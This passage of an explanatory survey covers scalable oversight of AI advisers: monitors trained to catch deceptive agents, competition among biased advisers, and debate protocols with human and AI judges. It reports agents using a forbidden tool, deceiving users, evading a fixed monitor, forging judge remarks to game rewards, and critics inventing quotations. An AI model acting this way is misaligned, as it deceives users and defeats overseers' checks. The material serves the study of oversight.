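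One defence is to choose what to check only after the adviser has answered. If an auditor draws a random sample from last month's real advice, nothing in the original conversations can reveal which answers the auditor will pick. But random audits can't prevent an adviser from lying about questions it knows nobody can check.

### Training a monitor alongside the agent

Pooling is easier when evaluators see only the final result. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* proposes adding a monitor, a second AI model that reads the full record of what an agent did. The user still sees only part of the record and rewards the agent for how the result looks. If the monitor suspects deception, it must quote evidence from the record and explain what it shows. A third model, the verifier, judges whether the accusation holds up. The agent's training score is then

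reward for the visible result − λ × penalty for verified deception,

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. The monitor earns c for a correct accusation and nothing for correctly reporting that there was no deception. It loses c for a false accusation or for missing a deception.

If the verifier never errs and the expected penalty exceeds what the agent can gain by fooling the user, every equilibrium of this game is honest. The paper also proves a version for an imperfect verifier, which requires that the penalty still be large enough to deter deception and that the verifier's average error on any report stay below c/2. A larger error could make a wrong report score better than a right one.

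The experiments used three small models. In one task, agents answered questions by searching the web but could also use a forbidden tool that revealed the answers. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the largest model, Qwen3-8B, used the forbidden tool almost every time. With the monitor, it almost never did, and it answered 47% of questions correctly without the tool, up from 33% before any of this training. In role-plays where agents had something to hide, it deceived users in 7% of cases with the monitor and 31% after ordinary training, though both figures are imprecise.

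The monitor had to keep learning. With a fixed monitor, deception fell at first and then rose again as the agent found wording that got past it. When the new method was run without updating the monitor, Qwen3-8B deceived users in 97% of role-plays. The monitor could be smaller than the agent, however. With a 3-billion-parameter monitor, the 8-billion-parameter agent deceived users in 6% of role-plays.

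The verifier was a weak point. One of its safeguards is a simple text search that confirms the quoted evidence appears in the record. Without this search, the verifier accepted about half of the invalid accusations, and the agent used the forbidden tool almost every time. The agent also did so when the verifier had to judge without reasoning step by step, because the verifier then rejected 87% of the valid accusations.

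The method depends on deception leaving evidence in the record. Using a forbidden tool leaves evidence, but a false forecast about the next five years may not, unless the record also contains what the adviser really expected. The tests covered the same kinds of task as the training, so they don't show how the agents would behave if they knew no monitor would read the record.

Honesty also made the agents less appealing in the role-plays, where an automatic score stood in for the user's approval. Qwen3-8B scored 3.16 after ordinary training and 2.41 after training with the monitor, while the smaller Qwen3-4B fell from 2.38 to −0.90. A company that trained its adviser with the monitor might therefore lose users to a rival that did not.

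## Rivalry among advisers with different aims

Some advisers have a stake in what the user decides. A drug company that builds a medical adviser profits when doctors prescribe its drugs, whichever adviser they consulted. The company therefore has a reason to slant its own advice, but it also loses sales when a rival's advice is slanted.

A user with only one such adviser may learn little. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, model a user who answers a series of yes-or-no questions and scores a point for each right answer. The adviser knows the answers but wants the user to say yes as often as possible. As in Bayesian persuasion, it commits in advance to a rule for what it will reveal. If the adviser chooses the rule that best serves its own aim, the user gains at most half the difference between an unaided score and a perfect one. When the answers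 are statistically independent, the user gains nothing. In an example with six related questions, the user's expected score rises from 3.1 to 3.9.

Several biased advisers can do much better than one. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* that competition can give the user nearly all the benefit of a perfectly aligned adviser, even if no single adviser comes close to sharing the user's aims.

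### When biases cancel

Suppose a doctor must choose between drugs A and B, and each is right for half the patients. The right drug is worth 10 and the wrong one 0. Each drug's maker offers an AI adviser that knows which drug a patient needs. Both advisers value a patient's recovery as much as the doctor does, but each gains an extra 15 when the doctor prescribes its maker's drug.

| Patient needs | Doctor prescribes | Value to doctor | Value to adviser A | Value to adviser B | Average of A and B |
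|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 10 | 25 | 10 | 17.5 |
| A | B | 0 | 0 | 15 | 7.5 |
| B | A | 0 | 15 | 0 | 7.5 |
| B | B | 10 | 10 | 25 | 17.5 |

Adviser A prefers drug A for every patient, and adviser B prefers drug B. But the average of their values is always 7.5 above the doctor's. Because this difference is constant, ranking the choices by the average gives the same order as the doctor's ranking.

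Market alignment generalises this example. A utility function assigns a number to every combination of an action and a state of the world. The convex hull of the advisers' utility functions is the set of all their weighted averages, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. Market alignment holds with error e if one of these averages, after adding a constant c, is always within e of the user's utility u:

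|w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + c − u| ≤ e for every action and every state.

In the drug example, both weights are one half, c is −7.5 and e is zero. If the doctor could also prescribe a generic drug that neither company makes, e would rise to 3.75, because both advisers are biased against the generic.

### Why some adviser would offer honest advice

In the simplest version of the model, each adviser commits to a policy, which is a rule for what to say given what it knows and what the user has said. Training an AI system and releasing it with fixed weights is one such commitment. The user works out how well she would do with each policy and then consults only the best adviser.

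Suppose adviser A recommends its own drug to everyone who needs it and to 40% of those who need drug B. If the doctor follows this advice, she averages 8 per patient, while adviser A averages 18.5 and adviser B 12.5. Now suppose adviser B offers to recommend the right drug every time. The doctor switches to adviser B and averages 10, and each adviser averages 17.5. Adviser B gains 5 by making this offer, so adviser A's slanted policy could not have been part of an equilibrium.

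The general proof uses the same idea. Let V be what the user gets in some equilibrium and V* what she would get from a perfectly aligned adviser with the same information. Suppose V is below V* − 2e.

1. Any adviser could switch to the aligned policy, and the user would then choose it, because V* is better than V.
2. In equilibrium no adviser gains by switching. Each adviser's utility is therefore no higher under the aligned policy than in equilibrium, and the same is true of their weighted average.
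3. Market alignment ties that average to the user's utility. Under the aligned policy the average is at least V* − c − e, and in equilibrium it is at most V − c + e.
4. So V* − c − e ≤ V − c + e, which means that V is at least V* − 2e. This contradicts the assumption.

The user never needs to know the weights, which appear only in the proof. But the guarantee is weak when e is large. With the generic drug available, the doctor could lose up to 7.5 of the 10 points that an aligned adviser would give her.

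The proof also requires that every adviser can offer the aligned policy, so they must all have the same information. If only drug A's maker knows about one of the drug's side effects, adviser B cannot offer to warn doctors about it. *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (2026) covers the case in which each adviser observes a different part of the truth.

### Consulting all the advisers

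Collina and colleagues prove similar guarantees for a user who talks to every adviser before acting, but these need further conditions.

| How the user takes advice | Further conditions | Guarantee in every equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluates every policy and consults only the best adviser | None | V* − 2e |
| Talks to all advisers and makes the best possible use of what they say | A single aligned adviser could lead her to the best action that anyone could choose with all the information | V* − 2e |
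| Talks to all advisers, reports her beliefs honestly and sometimes picks a worse action | Her own information adds less once she knows what the advisers know | The best possible result, minus 2e and minus losses from imperfect communication and choice |

The user in the last row is the most realistic because she makes mistakes. The better an action looks, the more likely she is to choose it, but she doesn't always choose the best one. However, the formula for her further losses gives a useful guarantee only after a huge number of messages. With ten possible actions, it would take more than 10³⁰ rounds of conversation to guarantee that these losses total less than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Real conversations may need far fewer, but the theorem does not show this.

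Opposed advisers do not help much if each ignores the other. In another of the paper's examples, a judge must convict or acquit a defendant who is guilty with probability two-thirds. The judge gets a utility of 2 from the right verdict and 1 from the wrong one. The prosecutor gains only from convictions and the defence only from acquittals, and their utilities add up exactly to the judge's.

Suppose each side chooses what to reveal as if the other did not exist. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because a judge with no further information would convict. The defence calls every innocent defendant innocent, and half of the guilty ones too, which leaves the judge just willing to acquit anyone it calls innocent. The judge averages 5/3, the same as if she convicted everyone, while full information would give her 2. Rivalry helps the judge because a prosecutor who knew the defence's policy would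 do better by exposing the guilty defendants whom the defence calls innocent.

### Do real models' aims average out?

Market alignment could arise because developers all try to match the user's aims and miss at random. Collina and colleagues give a formula for how many independently trained advisers would be enough. With 10 actions and 100 states, it takes about 2,100 advisers to bring e down to 0.05 with 95% confidence, and the user could still lose 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. No market has close to that many independent developers, and adding more would not average out errors they all share.

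Well-chosen weights can achieve more with fewer advisers. In one experiment, GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, played an ordinary person scoring 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset. The researchers created 100 imperfect copies by rewording its instructions. The best weighted average of the copies had a mean squared error about 52% lower than that of the best single copy. A similar experiment compared 100 versions of the model with people's average film ratings from the MovieLens dataset, and the best weighted average reduced the error by about 71%.

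But a simple average of the 100 versions predicted the film ratings worse than the best single version. It should have done very well if the versions' errors had been independent and centred on the truth. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a good combination exists, but counts against the idea that random errors cancel by themselves.

The researchers also used OpinionQA, a dataset that compares answers from nine language models with those of Americans surveyed by the Pew Research Center. Weighted combinations of the models generally matched an individual's opinions better than any single model did, and the match improved as more models were added.

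These experiments measured average error, but the theorem depends on the largest error across all actions and states. A combination could match the user's aims on nearly every question and still be badly wrong about a rare but important one.

The researchers tested the theorem's conclusion by computing equilibria of small games with up to six advisers. The user always did at least as well as the theorem guarantees. In some games she did no better, so no stronger general guarantee follows from the same assumptions. In most cases, much of the benefit came from adding a second adviser. However, the advisers were tables of numbers and the user knew exactly what each policy was worth, so the games test the mathematics but provide little evidence about how real AI models would compete.

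Real advisers also may not find an equilibrium. Yachbes and Tardos cite a 2024 result by Safwan Hossain and colleagues, who proved that with several advisers, computing even one adviser's best policy is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently.

### What if advisers want to be chosen?

The theorem assumes that an adviser cares about what the user does but not about whose advice she follows. That may be true of a drug company, but not of a company that relies on subscription income.

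The proof still works if being chosen is worth an extra f to each adviser. Every adviser except the one already chosen would then gain f by switching to the aligned policy. With k equally weighted advisers, any equilibrium that is worse for the user than V* must satisfy

V ≥ V* − 2e + f × (1 − 1/k).

In the example with the generic drug, 2e is 7.5 and there are two advisers, so a contract worth 15 to the winner would remove the doctor's loss completely. If advisers cared only about winning the contract, market alignment would not matter, because a losing adviser would always gain by offering a better policy.

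This depends on the user knowing which policy is better. In El and Zou's experiments, where simulated customers judged sales pitches immediately, competition for approval made the pitches more deceptive.

### When the user misjudges a policy

Collina and colleagues acknowledge that the user in their model uses the advisers optimally and draws correct conclusions from what they say. A real user has to estimate what each policy is worth. The paper does not cover errors in these estimates, but its proof extends to them.

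Suppose every estimate is within h of the truth, the user picks the policy with the highest estimate, and in some equilibrium she gets a value V below V* − 2h. The chosen policy's estimate is then at most V + h, which is less than V* − h, and no other policy has a higher estimate. An adviser that switched to the aligned policy would receive an estimate of at least V* − h, so the user would choose it. The rest of the original proof then applies, and V is at least V* − 2e. The user's loss is therefore at most the larger of 2e and 2h.

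The limit on the user's loss depends only on the larger of the two errors. If e is 3 points and h is 2, she loses at most 6 points, and better evaluation would not improve this guarantee. If h is 10 and e is still 3, she could lose up to 20, and adding advisers with more varied aims would not lower that limit.

h can be small for a policy chosen without regard to how the user evaluates it. Testing such a policy on 400 random cases with clear outcomes measures its success rate to within about 5 percentage points, 95% of the time, and using 10,000 cases reduces the margin to about 1 point. But h has to cover every policy that an adviser might offer, and an adviser can search for the ones that the user overrates most, so the relevant error is close to the evaluator's largest possible error rather than its average error.

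More testing doesn't help if the evaluation is biased. Even after a million installations, users would rate the installer that hid its failures 25 percentage points too high.

Under a more precise version of the bound, the loss is at most the larger of 2e and the sum of two errors: how far the user overrates the policy she chooses, and how far she underrates the aligned one. Users judged the honest installer accurately, so if it stands in for the aligned policy, that sum is 25 points, compared with an actual loss of 10.

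Underrating honest advice can be just as harmful. In the mole example, reviewers underrated the hedged answer by 35 points and the unhedged one by only 10, so the unhedged answer won despite being 15 points worse.

The theorem also assumes that the user knows what each policy is worth before she chooses, so it does not cover delayed checks. If the company replaces its model before the outcomes arrive, or the adviser can recognise an evaluation and behaves differently during it, the policy she measured is not the one she gets.

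People may also choose advisers on grounds other than the expected quality of their decisions. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) asked participants which of three AI advisers they would consult about a dilemma. In 40% of cases they picked one that shared their reasons but recommended a different decision, in 31% one that shared both their reasons and their decision, and in 29% one that shared only their decision. Choosing an adviser for its reasons is not necessarily a mistake, since it can be sensible to want a second view from someone with similar values. But the results suggest that an adviser can attract users by the reasons it gives, and a deceptive adviser can choose those reasons to suit each user.

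### One policy for everyone

Users in a market have different interests, so an adviser that helps one may disappoint another. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) compares advisers that can offer each user a different policy with advisers that must offer everyone the same one.

This example uses their construction. Gold lies at one of 200 sites, and two advisers know which. Two users, Ann and Bob, each get 1 for digging at the right site, 0 for digging at a wrong one and 0.01 for staying at home. Without advice, both stay at home. The first adviser gains 1/3 if Ann finds the gold and 2/3 if Bob stays at home. The second adviser has the same preferences with Ann and Bob swapped.

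If each adviser must tell everyone the same thing, both can keep silent in equilibrium. Each adviser gets 2/3 by staying silent, but would get only 1/3 by naming the site, because both users would then dig. When both advisers stay silent, the users, Ann and Bob, get 0.01 each instead of 1.

With personalised advice, the first adviser can tell only Ann about the gold, which raises its payoff to 1 as long as Bob stays at home. The second adviser has the same reason to tell Bob. Both users then find the gold, and each adviser gets 1/3, less than if both had kept silent.

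Collina and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They assume that each adviser's aims can be separated into parts that each concern one user, and that some weighted combination of the advisers' parts for a given user matches that user's interests. Under these assumptions, every user does nearly as well in every equilibrium as they would with an aligned adviser that has only the information all the advisers have in common. The advisers can have different information, but the guarantee doesn't cover facts that only one of them knows, such as the hidden side effect.

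New users can also make existing users worse off when everyone receives the same advice. In one example, an adviser informs a single user honestly, and her payoff is 1. When a second user arrives whom the adviser wants to keep uninformed, the adviser stops informing both, and the first user's payoff falls to 2/3. With personalised advice, existing users keep their guarantees.

Personalisation can remove one reason for advisers to keep silent, but it makes evaluation harder because users can no longer pool their evidence. With 10,000 pooled cases, users can measure a common policy to within about 1 percentage point, while a user with 100 cases of her own can measure a personal policy only to within about 10 points. Personalisation can therefore leave users worse off overall if advisers use it to exploit errors that no single user could detect.

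A stricter condition can protect users who all receive the same policy. Each adviser's aims must be close to a weighted combination of the users' interests, with no negative weights, and the advisers must be able to reveal everything they know. Each user can then lose up to 2e/λ, where λ is the largest weight that any adviser puts on that user's interests.

Collina and colleagues estimated these quantities from OpinionQA, treating demographic groups as users and language models as advisers. When they grouped people by political ideology, 1/λ for the worst-served group was about 7 with the best single model and over 10,000 with the worst. Adding one or two models reduced 1/λ by orders of magnitude. But even if 1/λ is 7, an error of 0.05 would allow a loss of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1.

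### When an extra model makes users worse off

Adding a model to a market can also reduce the average quality that users receive. *Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026) studies platforms that choose which developer's model to offer. Users go to whichever platform serves them best, and each platform tries to maximise its share of users, weighted by the quality they receive.

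In one example, two platforms serve two equally large groups of users. One model scores 0.90 with the first group and 0.35 with the second, while another scores 0.85 and 0.80. The platforms offer different models, so each group can use the one that scores higher with it, and the average score is 0.85. After a third model enters, both platforms adopt it and the average falls to 0.84.

Scores of 0.91 and 0.77 for the new model would produce this result. The platform that served the first group switches because the new model is slightly better for that group. The other platform then does better by sharing both groups than by keeping only the second, so it switches too, and neither platform offers the model that served the second group best.

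No user is deceived or mistaken in this example, and the average loss is only about 1%. The platforms can choose only from a fixed list of models, whereas the advisers in the selection theorem can offer any policy. Wei and colleagues also ran simulations with five image generators and up to six platforms. Users generally did better with more platforms, but the outcome never reached the best possible.

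### Older results on rival informants

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts considered interested parties who can withhold evidence but cannot forge it. Even a naive decision-maker reaches the right decision if, whenever she is about to make a wrong one, some party prefers the right one and can prove the relevant facts. The selection theorem has a similar structure, since slanted advice cannot last if some adviser gains by replacing it. But an AI adviser cannot prove a forecast about the next five years when it makes it.

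In *Competition in Persuasion* (2017), Matthew Gentzkow and Emir Kamenica asked when competing senders, such as advisers, reveal at least as much as they would if they colluded. In their model, senders commit in advance to what they will reveal. Competition is sure to reveal at least as much as collusion if each sender, acting alone, can add any further information to what the others disclose. An adviser that lacks its rivals' information cannot do this.

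Commitment is a reasonable assumption for a model with fixed weights. Collina and colleagues note that it fits less well as AI agents begin to remember past sessions and change over time, and that cheap-talk models may then be more relevant. Without commitment or proof, the user has to find questions that an adviser has no reason to answer falsely.

Marco Battaglini showed in 2002 that biased experts can have reason to advise honestly when a decision has more than one dimension. Suppose a health minister is planning a hospital. One expert wants it larger than the minister would, and another wants it further north, but otherwise they share the minister's aims. The minister can ask the first expert where to build and the second how large the hospital should be. Neither has a reason to lie about the question they are asked, however strong their bias on the other. The method requires the minister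 to know the direction of each bias, and it fails if both experts want a larger hospital.

Simply averaging the experts' answers would encourage them to exaggerate. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) models an adviser whose client may also consult a personal AI. The adviser can partly predict the AI's recommendation and shifts its own advice to counteract it.

For example, suppose an adviser wants a client to put 60% of her savings into shares and expects the AI to recommend 40%. There is an even chance that the client will consult the AI and average the two figures. To minimise the expected squared distance from 60%, the adviser should recommend 64%. The client then invests 64% if she doesn't consult the AI and 52% if she does, so she never invests the 60% that the adviser thinks is right.

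Vijay Krishna and John Morgan, in *A Model of Expertise* (2001), studied two perfectly informed experts who speak in turn about a decision with a single dimension. If both are biased in the same direction, the decision-maker gains nothing by consulting both instead of one. If their biases are opposed, consulting both always helps, but the experts still withhold some information when each speaks only once. They can reveal everything if they can rebut each other.

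## How debate lets one adviser expose another

Krishna and Morgan's experts needed a chance to rebut each other, and debate gives AI advisers that chance. Two advisers argue for different answers before a judge, who may be the user or a weaker AI model, and each is rewarded for convincing the judge. Unless the two collude, an adviser that lies faces an equally capable rival that gains by exposing the lie. The judge decides as soon as the argument ends, without waiting to see how the advice turns out.

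Debate can replace waiting only if the dispute comes down to something the judge can check now. Two advisers who disagree about how fast a bridge will rust can argue over measurements and chemistry. If each can only appeal to its own vast experience, as in the LessWrong thought experiment, the judge has nothing to check.

### From a long claim to one checkable step

Suppose an AI adviser writes a large change to a company's software and says it works. An engineer might need days to review all of it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a debate could make a full review unnecessary.

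A second AI reviews the change and claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The author traces the function step by step and argues that the value is right. The reviewer then disputes a single step, which calls a function from an outside library, and says the library doesn't behave as the author assumes. The author cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the documentation covers a different version from the one on the company's servers. The engineer can look up the version without understanding the rest of the change, and the adviser that got it wrong loses the debate.

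Repeated halving makes this quick, as it did in the search for the date when two predictions diverge. A critic can narrow a calculation of a million steps to a single step in 20 rounds by picking the half that contains the error each time. At least one half of a wrong calculation must contain an error, so a critic that knows where the error is can always point to it. A critic that challenges a correct calculation ends up attacking a correct step and loses.

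### What ideal debaters can settle

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems on such debates in 2018. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), they also proved that a judge limited to polynomial time can settle questions in PSPACE if both debaters play optimally.

"Polynomial-time" means the judge's work grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. PSPACE contains every question a computer could answer with similarly limited memory, however long it took. One example is which player wins the board game Hex from a given position, on a board of any size, if both play perfectly. The judge could never examine all the possible games, but two perfect debaters can settle the question by playing a single game.

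The proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. With limited computing power, an honest debater may know that its opponent's argument is wrong but be unable to find the error. Beth Barnes described this in 2020 as the obfuscated arguments problem.

For example, suppose a dishonest adviser claims that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows both advisers that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows an efficient way for an ordinary computer to find its factors. The dishonest adviser divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest adviser can only guess which. The range it picks is then divided in the same way, and after several rounds it will almost certainly have guessed wrong. Such arguments also arose unplanned in Barnes's experiments.

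### Debates between limited advisers

In 2024 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed doubly-efficient debate, which avoids the problem by requiring the adviser to write out its whole argument in steps that a human could judge. The critic challenges one step and the judge checks only that step. An honest adviser can then win with a feasible amount of computation, even against an opponent with vastly more. The prime number trick fails because the dishonest adviser would have to write out a check of every possible factor.

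The drawback is that many useful arguments become too long to write. In the software example, the author would have to document why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

Prover-estimator debate is meant to keep the quick narrowing while preventing either side from hiding a flaw. One adviser, the prover, splits its claim into a few smaller claims. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a claim whose probability it thinks is wrong, says whether the figure is too high or too low, and splits that claim in turn. The prover earns more for a larger error by the estimator, but loses if it named the wrong direction. The human judges only the last claim.

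Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten smaller claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator can give each claim a 90% chance of being true while maintaining that one is false. The claim the prover chooses is probably true, in which case the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover hides the flaw again in the next round, the error falls to at most 0.01. The prover therefore earns very little, even though the estimator never finds the flaw.

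Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees. First, an estimator can keep a dishonest prover from profiting on average, however obscure the argument, using not much more computation than the prover. The bound on this computation grows about eightfold with each extra claim in a split, so each split must contain few claims.

The second guarantee is that an honest prover wins if it can answer every smaller question that comes up and its argument is stable. Stability means that if each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then

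probability that the conclusion is wrong ≤ ρ × ε,

where ρ is a fixed number. For example, suppose two-thirds of the studies on a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn this, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance. An argument with 20 steps that must all hold has a ρ of 20, so the same doubts about each step could add up to 20%. (The first version of the theorem used a faulty definition of stability, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since corrected.)

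A true claim can lose if its only available arguments are more fragile than the protocol allows. This is the safer kind of mistake, but it may leave a user without an answer they need. The reward for honesty can also be tiny. The theorem guarantees an honest prover an average payoff of only 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels of splitting. With ρ = 4 and five levels, that is about 0.00024, while the payoff from a single round can be as high as 1. Training would have to detect this difference among much larger random variations.

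The first attempt to train this protocol did not get far enough to test its defence against hidden flaws. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions about long passages. The smallest estimator stayed at around 60% accuracy, the provers hardly improved, and their smaller claims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the incentives the theory assumes and what gradient-based training, the standard way of adjusting a model, teaches. They do not think the failure refutes the theory. They regard the mismatch as structural and not just a matter of scale, although they think small models and shallow debates probably contributed to the failure.

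### What human judges learn from debates

Researchers usually test whether the rival makes a difference by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can often question the adviser. In the most common version, researchers assign the answer, which is wrong half the time.

Early results depended on what the judge could see. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debate helped when the debaters could read a passage hidden from the judge. That year Zachary Kenton and colleagues got mixed results when nothing was hidden. Debaters who quote a hidden passage give the judge new facts, but an adviser's critic may have to explain a mistake in something the user has already read.

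*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test with people, in which 507 participants judged claims about ten little-known topics in science and technology. The test used no hidden passage. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, who each had three turns of up to 100 words. About half of the judges started with a mistaken general view of the topic.

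After reading a debate, 57.6% of judges chose the right claim, up from 41.3% before it. In the consultancy group, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

This comparison is weaker than it looks. The debate group started below the 50% that guessing would give, so even judges who changed their answers at random would have improved on average. With only about 90 and 80 judges in the two groups, the nine-point difference between their final scores could easily be due to chance.

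The evidence is stronger with the addition of a second group of judges, who read a debate before discussing it with one another. Across both groups, 61.3% of the judgements after the debate were right, which would be hard to achieve by guessing. The rival may have supplied counter-evidence that people tend to miss when they check alone, as Recchia and colleagues' participants did.

An accuracy of 61% is still low for anyone who has to act on the verdict. Judges who were at least 85% confident after the debate were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the total. Voting among several judges raised accuracy to 62.5%, or 65.3% when votes counted in proportion to confidence. Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy.

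### When AI judges benefit

Few users could afford to have people judge every debate, which is why much of the research uses AI judges. Debate's effect on their accuracy varies widely. In the study by Carro and colleagues, debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this may be due to chance, and that of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. AI judges can also be more accurate than people. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), AI judges that imitated people with strong beliefs about COVID-19 reached 78.5% accuracy with debate, compared with 70.1% for human judges.

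In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer an explanation for some of this variation. They gave five pairs of models programming problems or visual puzzles. In each pair, the stronger model proposed an answer, and a second copy of it acted as critic and could agree or disagree. The weaker model judged whether the answer was right. In the consultancy condition, the proposer defended its own answer without a critic. This is a fairer comparison with debate than making an adviser argue for something it thinks is false.

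Debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three pairs and had no effect in the other two. The score gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones. Where debate helped, it mostly stopped judges from accepting wrong answers.

In those three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was only about as good as the judge, and the judge treated its objections as testimony and checked less than it did without a critic. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, especially since the three that debate helped were also the most capable. But a user could test for both conditions before relying on a debate.

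A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. In the theory, many rounds matter because the judge cannot follow the whole argument. In these experiments the judge saw the problem and the complete answer from the start, so the result doesn't contradict the theory.

### Training advisers to win

The original proposal was to train AI systems by debate, which tests the judge harder than a few arguments between models not trained to debate. In 2024, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported that such training raised judges' accuracy by 4 percentage points, while training for consultancy did not raise it.

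In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested debate on a larger model at Google DeepMind. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on difficult mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. In ordinary training, the judge read each solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right, and the solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour. In debate training, a critic first argued that the solution was wrong, and its reward was the share of votes against the solution. The same model learned to be both solver and critic.

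| What determined the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge alone | 72.6% |
| The judge after reading a critique | 74.7% |
| The known correct answers | 77.3% |

The more important difference appeared later in training, when the model without a critic learned to fool the judge. Its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained remarks made to look as if they came from the judge or a critic. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. The difference matters most for advice that nobody can score, because developers would not know when to stop training.

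The critic did not become honest. Even when instructed to confirm correct solutions, it received more reward for attacking them, and late in training it rarely conceded. It sometimes pointed out real gaps and sometimes quibbled over the wording of the problem. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the question. Letting the solver reply made the weakened judge more accurate.

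Without a limit on length, the critic wrote long attacks and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle mistakes. Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models and methods, debaters will usually learn to exploit the judge unless such limits prevent it.

Rivalry without criticism did worse than no rivalry, because the model learned to exploit the judge faster when the judge chose the better of two solutions than when the judge assessed them one at a time. A user who picks the more convincing of two answers is in a similar position to the judge choosing between two solutions.

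It is still unclear whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training by generating many solutions and critiques and selecting those the judge rated highest. On 28 problems, adding a critic usually made solutions more accurate, but selecting stronger critiques did not clearly improve accuracy further. Kenton and colleagues, however, found that adding critics with fixed weights did not improve results.

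The methods may explain the difference. Selection can only find tricks that the solver already produces occasionally, whereas long training can develop new ones that a fixed critic has not encountered. Similarly, the monitor in the earlier experiment on deceptive agents stopped working when it no longer learned.

### Measuring whether honesty pays

Most of these studies measure how often the judge is right, which can be misleading. Suppose a judge believes everything its adviser says. If the adviser happens to be truthful 90% of the time, the judge is right 90% of the time, but the adviser would be rewarded just as much for lying.

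Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose measuring the incentive directly. They run the same question twice, with the adviser arguing for the true answer in one run and for the false answer in the other. If the judge believes the adviser with probability p when it argues for the truth and q when it argues for the falsehood, the agent score difference is

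log p − log q.

With p = 0.8 and q = 0.6, the difference is 0.29. For the judge who believes everything, p and q are both 1 and the difference is zero, so the adviser gains nothing extra by being honest.

The experiments used a variant that avoids infinite values and equals 2 × (p − q), so half of it is the detection gap if we count the judge's disbelief as a failed check. The table shows the averages for 100 primary-school mathematics problems, with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

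| What the judge hears | Agent score difference | Detection gap |
|---|---|---|
| Two debaters | 1.37 to 1.42 | 68 to 71 points |
| No adviser | 1.24 | 62 points |
| One argument, with no questions | 1.23 | 61 points |
| One adviser that the judge can question (consultancy) | 0.28 to 0.37 | 14 to 18 points |

Debate gave the strongest incentive for honesty, but much of it came from the judge's own knowledge. An adviser rewarded only for agreeing with the judge's prior opinion would already have faced a gap of 62 points. On questions the judge couldn't answer alone, that part of the incentive would disappear, and these results don't show how much of debate's advantage would remain.

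It is more surprising that the judge did so badly when it could question a lone adviser. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that the conversation gives the adviser more chances to manipulate the judge. Researchers also told lone advisers, but not debaters, that it didn't matter whether their arguments were correct, which may have contributed. Both kinds of adviser lied only because researchers told them to, so the experiment measures how well lying would work, not how often an adviser would choose to lie.

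### Correct verdicts and selective evidence

An adviser can give a correct answer, win the debate and still use its arguments for another purpose. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The adviser correctly argues that it is, but chooses evidence that also suggests maintenance was neglected. If it wants a rival firm to win the maintenance contract, it may achieve this without saying anything false, because nobody asked the other adviser to dispute who was to blame.

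In Holland and colleagues' framework, strategic interactive oversight, an adviser aims both to do well at the official task and to influence what else the judge learns. The danger is greatest when many arguments would win, because the adviser can then choose the one that best serves its hidden aim.

One analysis calculates how much an adviser could convey in a version of doubly-efficient debate. The adviser reports a probability for each step of a long calculation, and a cross-examiner can stop the debate and challenge any of these probabilities. The judge then checks that step and rules against the adviser if the reported probability is off by at least 1/(4d). The value of d is at least 150, and it is larger when the final answer is more sensitive to small errors, so the judge tolerates errors of at most about 0.17 percentage points.

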